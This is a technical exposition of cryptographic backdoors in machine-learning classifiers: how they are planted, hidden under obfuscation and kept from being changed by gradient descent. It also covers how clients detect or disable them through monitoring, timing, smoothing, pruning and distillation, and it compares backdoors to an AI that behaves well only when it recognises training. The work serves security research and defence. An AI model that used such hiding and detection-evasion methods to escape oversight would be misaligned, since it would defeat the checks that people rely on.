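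*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* builds another construction from the 2022 paper, for a simple kind of network with a random first layer, using only standard numerical software. One reason for choosing this construction was that it is harder to build than a backdoor hidden only from queries. A trainer can add any rule to a model that the client can only query, but when the client can inspect the weights, every weight must look like the result of honest training.

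Van Harskamp had already built two such backdoors for a toy task, deciding whether a point lies inside a circle. In a network of the same kind, accuracy was 99.31% on ordinary points and 6.62% on backdoored ones, compared with 99.36% for the clean network. His other network classified only 54.62% of the points correctly even without a backdoor.

### Honest uses of the same check

A check that only the holder of a secret can trigger also has legitimate uses. Ngo and colleagues implemented three with Dilithium2 and ResNet-18: marking a model's owner, restricting access to authorised users, and tracing leaked copies. The table gives accuracy on the relevant pictures, first with the right credentials and then with the wrong ones. For tracing, the second figure is the average accuracy when they tested a copy against other users' labels.

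| Use | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the owner | 100% / 14% | 100% / 0% |
| Authenticating users | 92.26% / 9.91% | 80.11% / 0.09% |
| Tracing leaked copies | 100% / 10.04% | 100% / 0.10% |

The figures for wrong credentials are about what random guessing would produce, which is 10% with ten classes and 0.1% with 1,000. The 14% comes from only 100 pictures, so a result four points above the expected 10% would not be unusual.

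An owner can use the backdoor to identify copies of a classifier. The owner gives an auditor 100 pictures of handwritten digits, each with a signature and an assigned label unrelated to the digit. The auditor then submits the pictures and signatures to a suspected copy. If it returns all 100 assigned labels, it contains the owner's signature check. In this experiment, each signature covers the whole picture, so nobody can reuse it with another picture.

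Ngo and colleagues prove that the mark survives any change to the classifier's weights, provided the signature check stays in place. But the thief in their scenario has stolen the model and may be able to delete the check. They acknowledge that their schemes require black-box access, which is a poor fit for a thief who has the files, and that the mark doesn't stop a rival from training a new model on the marked model's answers.

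Passing the test is also weak evidence of ownership, because anyone with a copy of the network can attach their own signature check and pass too. The auditor learns only who holds the key to the check, so the owner still needs other evidence of having trained the network.

**Authenticating users.** This use reverses the check, as in the robust classifier by Garg and colleagues, so the model gives its real answers only when the signature is valid. Users submit their signing key with each batch of pictures. The system uses that key to sign part of the first picture, then verifies the signature.

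Sending signing keys to the service gives up the main advantage of a signature, which is that the verifier never needs the signing key. Whoever runs the service, or breaks into it, can collect the keys and impersonate the users, just as with stolen passwords. Users could instead sign their own batches and send only the signatures. Each signature would then have to cover the whole batch, because the experiment encodes only a small corner of the first picture, and many pictures have identical corners.

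The false answers can also reveal the true ones. When a user supplies a wrong key, the program swaps the highest score with the score of a class chosen by a keyed hash, and leaves the other scores unchanged. Suppose the true scores are 9 for cat, 6 for dog, 2 for truck and 1 for ship. One wrong key might move the 9 to truck, leaving cat with 2, and another might move it to ship, leaving cat with 1. The user sees truck score highest with one key and ship with the other. Cat is the only other class whose score changes, so cat is the real answer. This works if the service returns all the scores and the hash uses the key that the user supplied, as the description suggests. Returning only the top label would prevent it.

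**Tracing leaked copies.** Each user receives a copy of the model with a different verification key and different labels for the same 100 pictures. If a copy leaks, the owner tests it with each user's key and labels to see whose it matches. Ngo and colleagues simulated 100 users. Every copy scored 100% on its own labels, and the highest score on another user's labels was 23% for CIFAR-10. Chance alone would produce about one score that high in 9,900 such comparisons, so the owner is very unlikely to accuse the wrong user.

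The simulation doesn't include users who try to avoid being traced. Every user has a full copy and could remove the check before passing the copy on. Two users could also compare their copies and, if the classifier is the same in both, locate the check from the differences.

*LoRo-Mark* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, letting a key holder trigger a mark that others can't detect. It concludes that a construction made for classifiers can't be reused here, because agents reason in several steps and call outside tools, and it presents a separate protocol.

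## What a detector learns from more than queries

The proof about queries applies to a detector that submits inputs and reads labels. A real client often has more information. The bank, for example, may hold the program's files, keeps a log of the applications it receives, and can measure how long the program takes to answer.

### Reading the model

Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the basic signature check from someone who reads the network, and they could not prove that even their four-layer lattice version would escape notice. An engineer who finds the check can't produce a valid signature but can still show the bank what one would do. A single bit s in the network records whether the signature is valid, and s is 0 on every input that the bank can feasibly produce. But the engineer controls the program and can set s to 1 by hand while it runs. The program's answer then depends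 only on the bit y, whatever else the application contains.

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Their signature backdoor is non-replicable, but someone who inspects the network can see it. They also built backdoors that stay hidden under inspection, but anyone can copy those. They thought obfuscating the network might make the signature check harder to remove, but that the standard guarantee of obfuscation was too weak to hide the backdoor.

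Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) turns a circuit into another with the same output on every input. It is secure if no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of any two circuits that have the same size and agree on every input. This guarantee doesn't apply if the circuits disagree on even one input. The clean and backdoored classifiers disagree on some inputs with valid signatures, so iO doesn't cover them, even though nobody without the signing key can find such an input. Ordinary training also doesn't end with obfuscation, so an obfuscated network would look unusual.

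### When honest models are obfuscated too

Kalavasis and colleagues solved the simpler problem by redefining honest training. In their "honest obfuscated pipeline", the trainer produces a network by any method, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. A malicious trainer follows the same steps but adds a backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it. The detector therefore has to distinguish an obfuscated network with a backdoor from an obfuscated network without one.

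To use iO, the construction adds a second condition to the signature check. This condition uses a pseudorandom generator, PRG, which stretches a random seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. The trainer picks a secret seed z and stores only PRG(z) in the circuit. The high-order bits of an input serve as the message, and the low-order bits hold a candidate seed and a signature. The backdoor activates only if PRG maps the candidate seed to the stored value and Verify accepts the signature.

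The argument that a reader can't detect this backdoor compares three circuits:

1. The backdoored circuit stores PRG(z). Suppose the trainer had stored a truly random string u of 2λ bits instead. No efficient detector would notice the difference, because it could then tell the generator's output from random bits.
2. The circuit with u almost certainly has no working backdoor. There are 2^(2λ) strings of that length, and PRG can produce at most 2^λ of them, so a seed for u exists with probability at most 2^(−λ). For λ = 128, that is less than 1 in 10³⁸. Without such a seed the backdoor can never open, and the circuit agrees with the clean one on every input.
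3. iO therefore applies to the circuit with u and the clean circuit, and no efficient detector can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

The obfuscated backdoored circuit thus looks like the obfuscated circuit with u, which looks like the obfuscated clean circuit. The signature check makes the backdoor non-replicable, but the seed is needed to hide it. With a signature check alone, the second step would fail because valid signatures exist for every verification key.

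The third step also requires the honest and backdoored circuits to be the same size. The honest pipeline must therefore pad its circuits with idle gates, since a detector might otherwise tell the two apart by counting gates.

The delivered model contains the verification key and PRG(z), but not the signing key or z. Obfuscation is therefore needed only to hide that a check exists.

The assumption about honest training matters because undetectability depends on what the client expects. If the bank expects an ordinary trained network, it will see at once that an obfuscated one is different, and it can refuse it. Snoogle therefore needs a client who regards obfuscation as normal. Kalavasis and colleagues give commercial reasons why a client might. Obfuscation protects a company's designs from competitors and makes it harder to extract training data from the weights. They compare it to Microsoft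 distributing Office as binary code without the source. With good obfuscation, a company could let customers run its models on their own computers while revealing little more than the outputs.

Obfuscation is meant to reduce white-box access to roughly what queries would give, so a bank that insists on receiving the weights but accepts them in obfuscated form gains little.

This settles the open question only if such a pipeline counts as natural. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* calls the honest models contrived, since even they must contain obfuscated circuits, and calls current iO-based constructions far from practical. Its own white-box undetectable backdoor needs neither signatures nor obfuscation. The trainer generates the network's random first layer together with a secret vector, which makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

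### A backdoored input in the log

Once a customer submits a backdoored application, the bank's log contains an input that the bank could not have found by guessing. A person or program reviewing the log can test this input by changing single bits and resubmitting it. Any change makes the signature invalid, so the backdoored classifier falls back on the clean one.

A monitor can test a logged, backdoored picture of 32 × 32 pixels by choosing 20 of its 3,072 values at random and flipping the lowest bit of each, one at a time. Changes this small rarely affect the clean classifier, so all 20 altered pictures should get the clean label. If the logged picture has a different label, the monitor has found, with 21 queries, that it is an exception among its neighbours.

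A natural adversarial example behaves differently. Suppose a classifier adds up weighted pixel values and answers +1 if the total is positive, and an attacker has nudged a picture until its total is just above zero. Flipping the lowest bit of a pixel value raises or lowers the total slightly. Even if the total is so close to zero that any decrease makes it negative, only about half of the flips restore the old label, because the other half raise the total. All 20 flips would restore it about once in a million tries. If the attacker has gone a little further past the boundary, no single flip restores it. Real networks are more complicated, but they usually behave similarly over such tiny distances.

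The test finds nothing if the clean classifier would have given the same label, for example when a customer paid Snoogle for an approval they would have received anyway. Goldwasser and colleagues also mention that error-correcting codes can make the backdoor less brittle, in which case single flips might not be enough. The test also doesn't expose the signing key, because the altered inputs get only the clean classifier's answers.

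The image classifiers by Ngo and colleagues are a weaker implementation that reveals more, because the signature covers only a short hidden message. Flipping a bit of the message or signature restores the clean label, while flipping the lowest bit of a value elsewhere normally changes nothing. A monitor could therefore locate the hidden data by flipping each of the 3,072 lowest bits in turn.

If the monitor can also read the network, it can do much better by extracting the verification key and running Verify on every logged input. Ordinary inputs have a negligible chance of passing, so every input that passes is backdoored, including those whose label didn't change. This would give the bank a list of the applications Snoogle altered, so the bank should save a copy of the check before removing it from the program.

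With the obfuscated backdoor, the monitor can't read the verification key from the model. But it can still test a logged input by flipping bits, because changing the message, seed or signature deactivates the backdoor. A single logged input can therefore reveal a backdoor that nobody can detect by reading the model.

### A game about one input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the monitor's task into a formal game. They gave the defender a particular input to judge because the 2022 results had shown that detection can be impossible without one. The game has four steps:

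1. The attacker chooses a population of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
2. A referee draws an input x\* at random from the population. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker, who now knows x\*, chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a share ε of the population.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender sees the function's full description and must decide which pair it is.

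A defender who guesses wins half the time. The attacker must choose f before learning x\*, because otherwise the defender may be unable to do meaningfully better than guessing. For example, suppose f and f\* each output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew x\* could make f output 1 there and make f\* output 1 at some other random point. Either way, the defender would get a function and a random input on which it almost certainly outputs 0, so the two cases would look the same.

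For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. If the VC dimension is D, the best achievable chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(D·ε)),

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender is nearly certain to win if ε is much smaller than 1/D.

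The winning strategy is to relearn the function. The defender collects the function's answers on a random sample of inputs, trains a predictor on them, and uses it to predict the label of the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and reports a backdoor if most predictions disagree with the function's label. This works because a small sample probably contains none of the inputs whose labels the attacker changed. With D = 1,000 and ε equal to one in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including a changed input, and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

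The predictor in this proof takes exponential time. For classes that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, Christiano and colleagues use that algorithm instead and get an efficient defence. However, they also built an artificial class of functions that is easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently, in a setting where every program can consult a shared random function.

### Checking how the answer came about

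For decision trees, a defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree tests single bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. Christiano and colleagues proved that if inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check how many bits the tree tested before reaching the leaf.

For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and never test the same bit twice on one path, and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2^(−k). Let x\* reach depth k in f and depth k\* in f\*. The trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as x\*, and these make up at least 2^(−(k + k\*)) of all inputs, so k + k\* must be at least 40. In the original tree, a random input reaches depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. If x\* reaches a depth below 20 there, it must reach depth 21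 or more in the backdoored tree. A defender who reports a backdoor at any depth of 20 or more is therefore wrong in at most about one game in a thousand.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function reached its answer. Watching the bit s in Snoogle's network would be another example. But examining the parts of a function one by one isn't always enough. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input, yet each of its gates often receives every combination of values on random inputs, so no single gate reveals the backdoor.

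They are interested in these defences because they treat backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only when it recognises that it is in training. Relearning such a system's behaviour is less reassuring, since a similar learning process produced the problem. The analogy is imperfect because a trained system's bad behaviour need not work for a randomly chosen trigger.

Christiano and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions and iO exist, there is no efficient defence for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express any efficient classifier. The attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose labels look random to anyone without its key. After learning x\*, the attacker "punctures" the key so that it can no longer be used to compute the label of x\* but still gives the same labels for all other inputs. The backdoored function uses the punctured key and stores the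 wrong label for x\*. Obfuscation hides the fact that x\* is handled differently, and the right label can't be worked out from the punctured key, so a defender who has both the full program and the trigger does barely better than guessing.

The attacker in this proof chooses a function whose labels look random, whereas loan decisions follow patterns that a defender could use. The theorem therefore rules out an efficient defence that works for every circuit, but particular kinds of models may still be defensible.

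The game also differs from Snoogle's scheme in the order of events. In the game, the trigger is an ordinary input, and the attacker builds the function around it. Snoogle delivers the program first and alters each application afterwards. If a predictor were trained on the program's answers to ordinary applications, its training data would contain no valid signatures, so it would learn only the clean classifier's behavior and might well expose a backdoored application. But the guarantee doesn't cover backdoored applications, because they aren't drawn from the ordinary population. The negative result doesn't help Snoogle, because a monitor who can read the basic construction can detect backdoored applications by running Verify.

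### Time and memory

The proof that the backdoor is undetectable by queries doesn't cover response times, and the signature check runs on every input. In the implementations so far, the delay added by the check ranges from too small to measure to more than 25 times the classifier's own running time.

To notice the delay, a client needs to know how long a clean program would take. The bank left the design to Snoogle, so it doesn't know this. A client who ordered a standard architecture can time an ordinary copy of it on the same computer. Even then the delay may be small, because the check runs in parallel with the classifier and need not add any layers. A computer with enough spare processors could finish both at the same time.

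The extra units still take up memory. The verification key in Van Harskamp's check for a small language model consists of 32 tables of 96 × 96 bytes, about 295,000 bytes if the program stores them in full. A client who knows how many weights the architecture should have can notice a surplus without understanding what it does.

Detecting a small delay takes many measurements. Suppose response times vary by about 10 milliseconds between queries, and the backdoor's signature check adds 0.1 milliseconds. A single measurement can't reveal that delay, but the average of a million has an error of only about 0.01 milliseconds, a tenth of the delay.

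A detector can sometimes find evidence of a backdoor without a clean copy of the classifier. If the signature check is ordinary code, its running time may depend on the input. The standard program for Ed25519, for instance, rejects badly formed signatures before it starts the slow part of the calculation. A detector who suspects this scheme could time the classifier on two versions of an application, one with its last 512 bits set to ones and the other with those bits replaced by a signature made under the detector's own key. The check rejects the ones immediately but has to complete the calculation before it can reject the signature. An ordinary classifier would probably take about as long on both, so a consistent difference suggests a hidden check, and the detector doesn't have to forge a signature to find it. A network of threshold units doesn't have this weakness if the computer evaluates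 every unit on every input.

These measurements don't contradict the proof about queries, because response times can differ starting with the first query, before any query contains a valid signature.

White-box undetectability covers differences that come from the model's own calculations, such as the number of steps it takes. A detector with the model's full description can run it and count the steps. If the counts for honest and backdoored models differed on inputs the detector could produce, it could tell the models apart, and the backdoor would not be white-box undetectable. In the obfuscated pipeline, the padding and obfuscation that keep the detector from telling them apart also make honest models larger and slower.

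## Disabling the backdoor without finding it

The bank doesn't need to know whether there is a backdoor to stop Snoogle from using it. The simplest way is to alter every application slightly before the program reads it. This works because a signature on one message isn't valid for any other.

### How little noise it takes

If random noise flips each bit of a 512-bit signature with probability 1%, all the bits stay intact with probability 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6%. With a flip probability of 0.1%, they stay intact about 60% of the time.

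In the 2022 construction, noise in the rest of the input does just as much damage, because the signature covers it too. If each bit flips with probability 0.1%, all 24,576 bits of a 32 × 32 colour picture stay intact about once in 48 billion tries. The image backdoor by Ngo and colleagues survives noise more often because it signs only a short message. For the small pictures, the message and its signature take up at most 659 bits, and all of them stay intact about 52% of the time.

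The client can disable the backdoor in the 2022 construction by flipping one randomly chosen low-order bit of every input. Strong unforgeability, which also stops Snoogle's customers from making new backdoored inputs, guarantees that this works. If a backdoored input often stayed valid after such a flip, a forger could request one signature, flip a bit at random, and submit the result as a new message-signature pair. With the image backdoor, a single flip would usually miss the signed part, so the client could instead randomise the lowest bit of every colour value.

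A trainer who expects these measures can design a sturdier backdoor, so a client would prefer a guarantee that doesn't depend on the design.

### The smoothing theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues prove such a guarantee for smoothing, in which the client averages the model's outputs on many noisy copies of each input. Let h̃ be the delivered model, with outputs between −1 and 1. The smoothed model is

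H(x) = the average of h̃(x + t) over random noise t.

The noise t consists of d independent random numbers, one for each coordinate, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. (Here σ is the noise level and no longer a signature.) The theorem gives two bounds:

|H(x) − H(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖,

error(H) ≤ error(h̃) + 2Lσ√d.

In the first bound, e ≈ 2.718, so e√2 is about 3.84, and ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance between two inputs. If a backdoored input is much closer than σ to the original, both get nearly the same output. The second bound limits the loss of accuracy. A model's error is the average gap between its output and f\*(x), the average true label of cases like x. The values of f\* at two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most L·r, where L is a constant. More noise strengthens the first bound and weakens the second.

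The first bound holds because H(x) is a weighted average of h̃ over all points, with weights that form a bell around x, and H(x′) averages the same values with a bell around x′. No value is larger than 1 in size, so the two averages differ by at most the total difference in weights. That difference is small when the centres are close compared with σ, because the bells then overlap almost completely. The argument relies only on the range of h̃'s outputs, so the bound holds even if the trainer is malicious. The published proof omits a term in the expansion of a square, but the bound is correct. An exact calculation of the overlap improves the constant from 3.84 to about 0.8.

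The second bound comes from comparing h̃(x + t) with f\*(x). They differ by at most the model's error at x + t plus the change in f\* between x and x + t. Averaged over inputs and noise, the first term is error(h̃), and the second is at most L times the average length of t, which is no more than σ√d. The factor of 2 is a generous allowance for noisy copies that fall outside the region the inputs come from.

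This second bound requires the inputs to be spread evenly over their region. It also requires f\* to fall gradually to 0 at the region's edge, because the proof sets both functions to 0 outside it. Real data rarely meet these conditions, but the client can measure the error of H on held-out data instead. The first bound requires neither condition.

The theorem is about graded outputs because a model that gives only two labels, and uses both, must give different labels to some neighbouring inputs, however much the client smooths. Earlier work by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter certified labels, but only for inputs whose surroundings the original classifier mostly labels correctly. A client can't assume that a malicious trainer's model labels those surroundings correctly.

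The client can't compute the average exactly and has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. Under a standard bound on sampling error, about 106,000 copies are enough for the estimate to be within 0.01 of the true average 99% of the time, and about 1,060 are enough for it to be within 0.1. Neither figure depends on the size of the input.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a model of error ε, a true function with L = 1/d^¾, and noise of σ = εd^¼. The added error 2Lσ√d is then 2ε, so the smoothed model has an error of at most 3ε. Two inputs get outputs within ¼ of each other if their distance is at most

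εd^¼ / (4√2·e).

They conclude that an attacker has to flip a number of bits proportional to √d to change the output drastically.

But the constant in front of √d is tiny. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, L is 0.001, σ is 0.5, and the guaranteed distance is 0.5/15.4, or about 0.03. Flipping one bit from 0 to 1 moves the input by a distance of 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one flipped bit. The better constant of 0.8 raises the distance to only 0.16. With this choice of parameters, an input would need about 9 billion coordinates for the theorem to cover one flip, or about 17 million with the better constant.

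The results are somewhat better for pictures, since a 512-bit signature moves a 32 × 32 picture by only about 0.063 on average. To keep the outputs within ¼ of each other, the theorem requires σ to be about 0.96, which is almost the full range from black to full brightness and would obscure the picture. The better constant lowers this to 0.20, or about 51 of the 255 brightness steps. Changing one value by a single step would invalidate a signature on the whole picture, but the theorem's bound doesn't reflect this because it must hold for every possible function h̃.

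Smoothing also doesn't ensure that the answer is right. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The trainer has built in a secret list of favoured people whose returns always pass. If the model gives the wrong answer for a return and for everything near it, its answers for the noisy copies are wrong too, and so is their average. The first bound still holds, because neighbouring inputs get similar outputs.

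### Signatures that tolerate changes

A trainer who expects noise can protect the signature with an error-correcting code, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out. The simplest code writes every signature bit five times, and the check takes the majority value. If noise flips 1% of the bits, at least three of the five copies flip for only about one signature bit in 100,000. The whole signature is then recovered intact 99.5% of the time, up from 0.6% without the code. The encoded signature takes up 2,560 bits, or 83% of the lowest bits in a 32 × 32 picture.

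The attacker can beat smoothing only if the signature survives in more than half of the noisy copies. Suppose the clean answer is −1, the attacker wants +1, and a share q of the copies still triggers the check. The average answer is then 2q − 1. The attack fails if q is 0.6%, which gives an average of −0.99, and succeeds if q is 99.5%, which gives +0.99.

The five copies protect only the signature, but noise also alters the message. The trainer could sign a short text and protect it with an error-correcting code too, but then anyone could copy the text and its signature into other inputs. To tie the signature to the whole input, the trainer needs a check that accepts slightly altered messages.

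*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) uses signatures of this kind to watermark text from a language model. The watermark is designed to survive light editing while preventing anyone from transferring it to unrelated text. Except with negligible probability, the verifier accepts a message z with a given signature exactly when z is close to a message y for which the signer issued that signature.

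The construction uses a property-preserving hash P, which compresses messages. Anyone given only P(y) and P(z) can tell whether the messages y and z differ in more than a set number of bits.

1. To sign y, the signer computes P(y) and signs it with an ordinary scheme. The robust signature consists of P(y) and the ordinary signature.
2. To check z, the verifier first checks the ordinary signature on P(y), then computes P(z) and accepts if the two hashes indicate that y and z are close.

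To get a distant message accepted, a forger must either make a new pair of hash and ordinary signature, which breaks the ordinary scheme, or find two distant messages whose hashes wrongly indicate that they are close, which breaks the hash. Lin and colleagues construct schemes that tolerate changes to a constant fraction of the message's bits. These schemes need only strongly unforgeable signatures and collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same output.

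Unlike Ed25519 signatures, these grow in proportion to the message, because P(y) must hold enough information to undo every allowed pattern of changes. This follows from a proof by Lin and colleagues that, for any hash of this kind, someone with P(y) and a nearby z can work out exactly which bits differ. A 32 × 32 picture has 21,504 bits in its upper seven positions, and undoing changes to any 1% of them requires a hash of at least about 1,700 bits.

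The ordinary signature brings the total to more than 2,200 bits. The scheme tolerates changes to the message but not to the signature, so these bits need an error-correcting code as well. Writing each bit five times would take over 11,000 bits, but the picture has only 3,072 lowest bits. The trainer would need a much more efficient code or a larger picture.

### The price of tolerance

A backdoor that survives noise can't be fully non-replicable. If the check accepts noisy copies of a backdoored input, an observer who has that input can add noise to it and obtain a new backdoored input without the signing key. The client adds noise in the same way, so the trainer can't make the backdoor survive the client's noise but not the observer's. Lin and colleagues describe the same conflict for watermarks. If every altered text with a valid mark counted as a forgery, no mark could both survive editing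 and be unforgeable. They therefore count a text as a forgery only if it is far from everything the signer produced.

This weaker protection might be enough for Snoogle, depending on what a customer can change within the tolerance. A customer who can change only a few bits of a cleaned application can adjust the loan amount by a few dollars. But the check counts changed bits regardless of their meaning. If an application has 24,000 bits and the check tolerates changes to 1% of them, a customer can change 240 bits, or 30 characters of ordinary text. That may be enough to replace the name and the income, so several people could use one purchase.

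The client can respond with more noise or a different kind. The trainer must set the check's tolerance before delivery, whereas the client can choose the noise afterwards and keep the choice secret. The signatures by Lin and colleagues tolerate substituted bits but not insertions or deletions. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel moves nearly every bit to a new position, which could invalidate the signature even though the picture looks almost the same.

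For the backdoor to survive stronger noise, the trainer has to let backdoored inputs differ more from the originals. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a client could notice large changes by other means. They also warn that removing a robust enough backdoor might take so much noise that the classifier becomes useless on ordinary inputs. Smoothing is therefore most promising for tasks that tolerate a lot of noise, such as recognising large objects in photographs, and less suitable for loan forms, where a small change to a field can matter.

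### Training the model further

Clients often train a delivered model further on their own data, and one might expect this to damage the signature check. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the model's error. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If a tiny change in a weight has no effect on the loss, the weight does not change.

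Goldwasser and colleagues explain why training usually doesn't change the weights in the signature check. The client can't produce a valid signature, so the check outputs 0 on every training example. If its last unit is a threshold unit whose sum is below the threshold, a tiny change in any earlier weight leaves the output at 0. The same is true of a ReLU, which outputs its sum if this is positive and 0 otherwise. The clean classifier beside the check trains normally, so the client sees the accuracy improve, but the backdoor still works.

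This depends on how the client trains. Many training programs apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step even if the gradient is zero. Suppose the last unit of the check combines 1,000 tests, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 999.5. If the weights shrink by 0.1% and the threshold stays the same, the sum can't exceed 999, so the unit never outputs 1, even for a valid signature, and the backdoor stops working. But if the program shrinks the threshold in the same proportion, the unit works as before. Weight decay can't affect a check that runs as ordinary code outside the network, as in the implementation by Ngo and colleagues.

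### A network that cannot learn

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that any neural network can be converted into one that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever loss the client chooses. The new network is about three times as large and one layer deeper.

The construction places three copies of the original network side by side and gives all of them the same input. A final threshold unit takes the majority of their outputs v₁, v₂ and v₃, each 0 or 1, by testing whether

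v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2.

Changing a single weight inside one copy can affect only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The final unit also tolerates small changes. Unaltered copies always agree, so their votes sum to either 0 or 3. The threshold can move anywhere between those values, or any one of the three coefficients can drop from 1 almost to −½, without affecting the result. Since no small change in a single weight affects the output for any input, the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged.

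The proof covers losses that depend on the weights only through the network's outputs, so it doesn't apply to weight decay, which acts on the weights directly. It also doesn't apply to methods that change many weights at once and keep whatever works better, because changes in two copies together can change the outcome of the vote.

This protection also freezes the useful part of the model. A bank that tried to update such a program with this year's loans would find that its accuracy didn't change, however long the training ran, and would have good reason to ask why. The plain signature check is less conspicuous because the classifier beside it can still learn.

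### Pruning and replacement

Pruning means deleting the parts of a network that contribute little. A client can record the output of every unit on a large set of ordinary inputs and delete the units that always output 0, without knowing what any of them are for. In the basic construction, two of these units pass the attacker's answer to the final layer, and they become active only when a signature is valid. Deleting them disconnects the backdoor without changing the network's output on the recorded inputs. Most of the signature check remains in the network and still processes ordinary inputs, but it no longer affects the answer.

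Pruning can harm an honest network by deleting units that handle rare cases, such as an applicant over 100 years old. It can also fail against a more careful design, such as Thomas Read's formula, in which a client would find no idle units to delete.

Distillation goes further and replaces the whole network. The client submits ordinary inputs to the delivered model, records the answers, and trains a new model on them. The proof about queries implies that these answers are almost certainly the same as the clean classifier's. The new model therefore can't inherit the signature backdoor, and putting a valid signature in an input's low-order bits gives the holder of the signing key no control over it.

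The bank would need the computing power and expertise it hired Snoogle to provide, but it could get labelled data more easily. Learning from real loans means waiting years to see who repays, while the program labels any application immediately. The bank should generate or collect its applications independently of Snoogle's customers, because the program would label some cleaned applications wrongly. The fresh model may also be less accurate, and it can inherit any fault that appears in the program's ordinary answers, such as bias against one district.

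To keep rivals from distilling a watermarked model, Ngo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries or requiring users to authenticate. Snoogle could do the same if it kept the program on its own servers and sold only access, but not if the bank has a copy.

### Using the model without trusting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues ask when a client can remove every backdoor for less than the cost of training a new model. They compare the idea to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first finding them. Their starting point is a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 17 + 25, the user picks a random number u, say 60, and asks P for three other results:

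17 + 60 = 77, 25 − 60 = 65, 77 + 65 = 42 (all modulo 100).

Each answer is wrong with probability 15%, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. Whoever tampered with the answer to 17 + 25 gains nothing, because the user almost never asks that question.

The same idea works for models whose true function has enough structure. Suppose a credit score is close to a linear function, a weighted sum of the d numbers on the application plus a constant, and that applications are spread evenly over a convex region, one without dents or holes. To score an application x\*, the defender draws two random points on a straight line with x\*, chosen so that each point by itself looks like an ordinary random application. The defender gets the model's scores for both points, extends the straight line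 through those scores to estimate the score at x\*, and takes the median of several such estimates. A backdoor at or near x\* has almost no influence because the defender queries the model on random applications elsewhere.

Choosing the two points is the difficult part. In a 100-dimensional ball, only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume lies within half the radius, so nearly all random points are close to the surface. If x\* is the centre, the two points might be at distances of 0.98 and 0.99 of the radius. Extending the line to the centre can then magnify errors in the two scores almost 200 times.

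The theorem guarantees an answer within δ of the correct one only if both the model and the linear rule match the true scores to within δ/(20d) on most inputs. If each application contains 100 numbers (d = 100), guaranteeing an answer within 10 points requires a match to within 0.005 points. However, the defender needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with d, whereas learning the rule from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to d.

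For every x\*, including one the attacker picks, the guarantee holds except with negligible probability. But the attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the margin of δ. If the true labels contain only harmless random noise, the defender can use some labelled examples to estimate the attacker's bias and subtract it. The average answer is then exactly right, and the errors grow somewhat more slowly with d.

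For polynomials of degree k, the defender queries the model at k + 1 points on a line instead of two. The errors can grow by a factor of about (dk²)^k, multiplied by a further constant. For d = 100 and k = 2, (dk²)^k is 160,000. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that growth of roughly this kind is unavoidable without labelled examples. They give two polynomials that are nearly equal on almost all of a high-dimensional ball but differ by 1 at its centre. A defender can't tell which of the two is the true one by querying a model that is accurate on most inputs.

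### Rebuilding a yes-or-no rule

For yes-or-no decisions, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have a method that produces a complete new model. It applies when the inputs are uniformly random lists of +1s and −1s. Any function of such a list can be written as a weighted sum of products of coordinates. For example, the rule "approve if x₁ and x₂ are both +1" is

−½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂,

which equals 1 when both are +1 and −1 otherwise. The method requires that every weight in the true rule be either 0 or at least some τ in size. In the example, τ is ½. A decision tree that tests at most k coordinates always satisfies this with τ = 2^(1−k).

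The defender first queries the model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find the products with large weights. Each weight is an average over all inputs, so changing a few of the model's answers barely changes it, and a trainer can't tamper with the list of products without making the model inaccurate. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weights from independently collected labelled examples. Any other sufficiently accurate model would have led to almost exactly the same result, so the trainer's choices have almost no effect on it.

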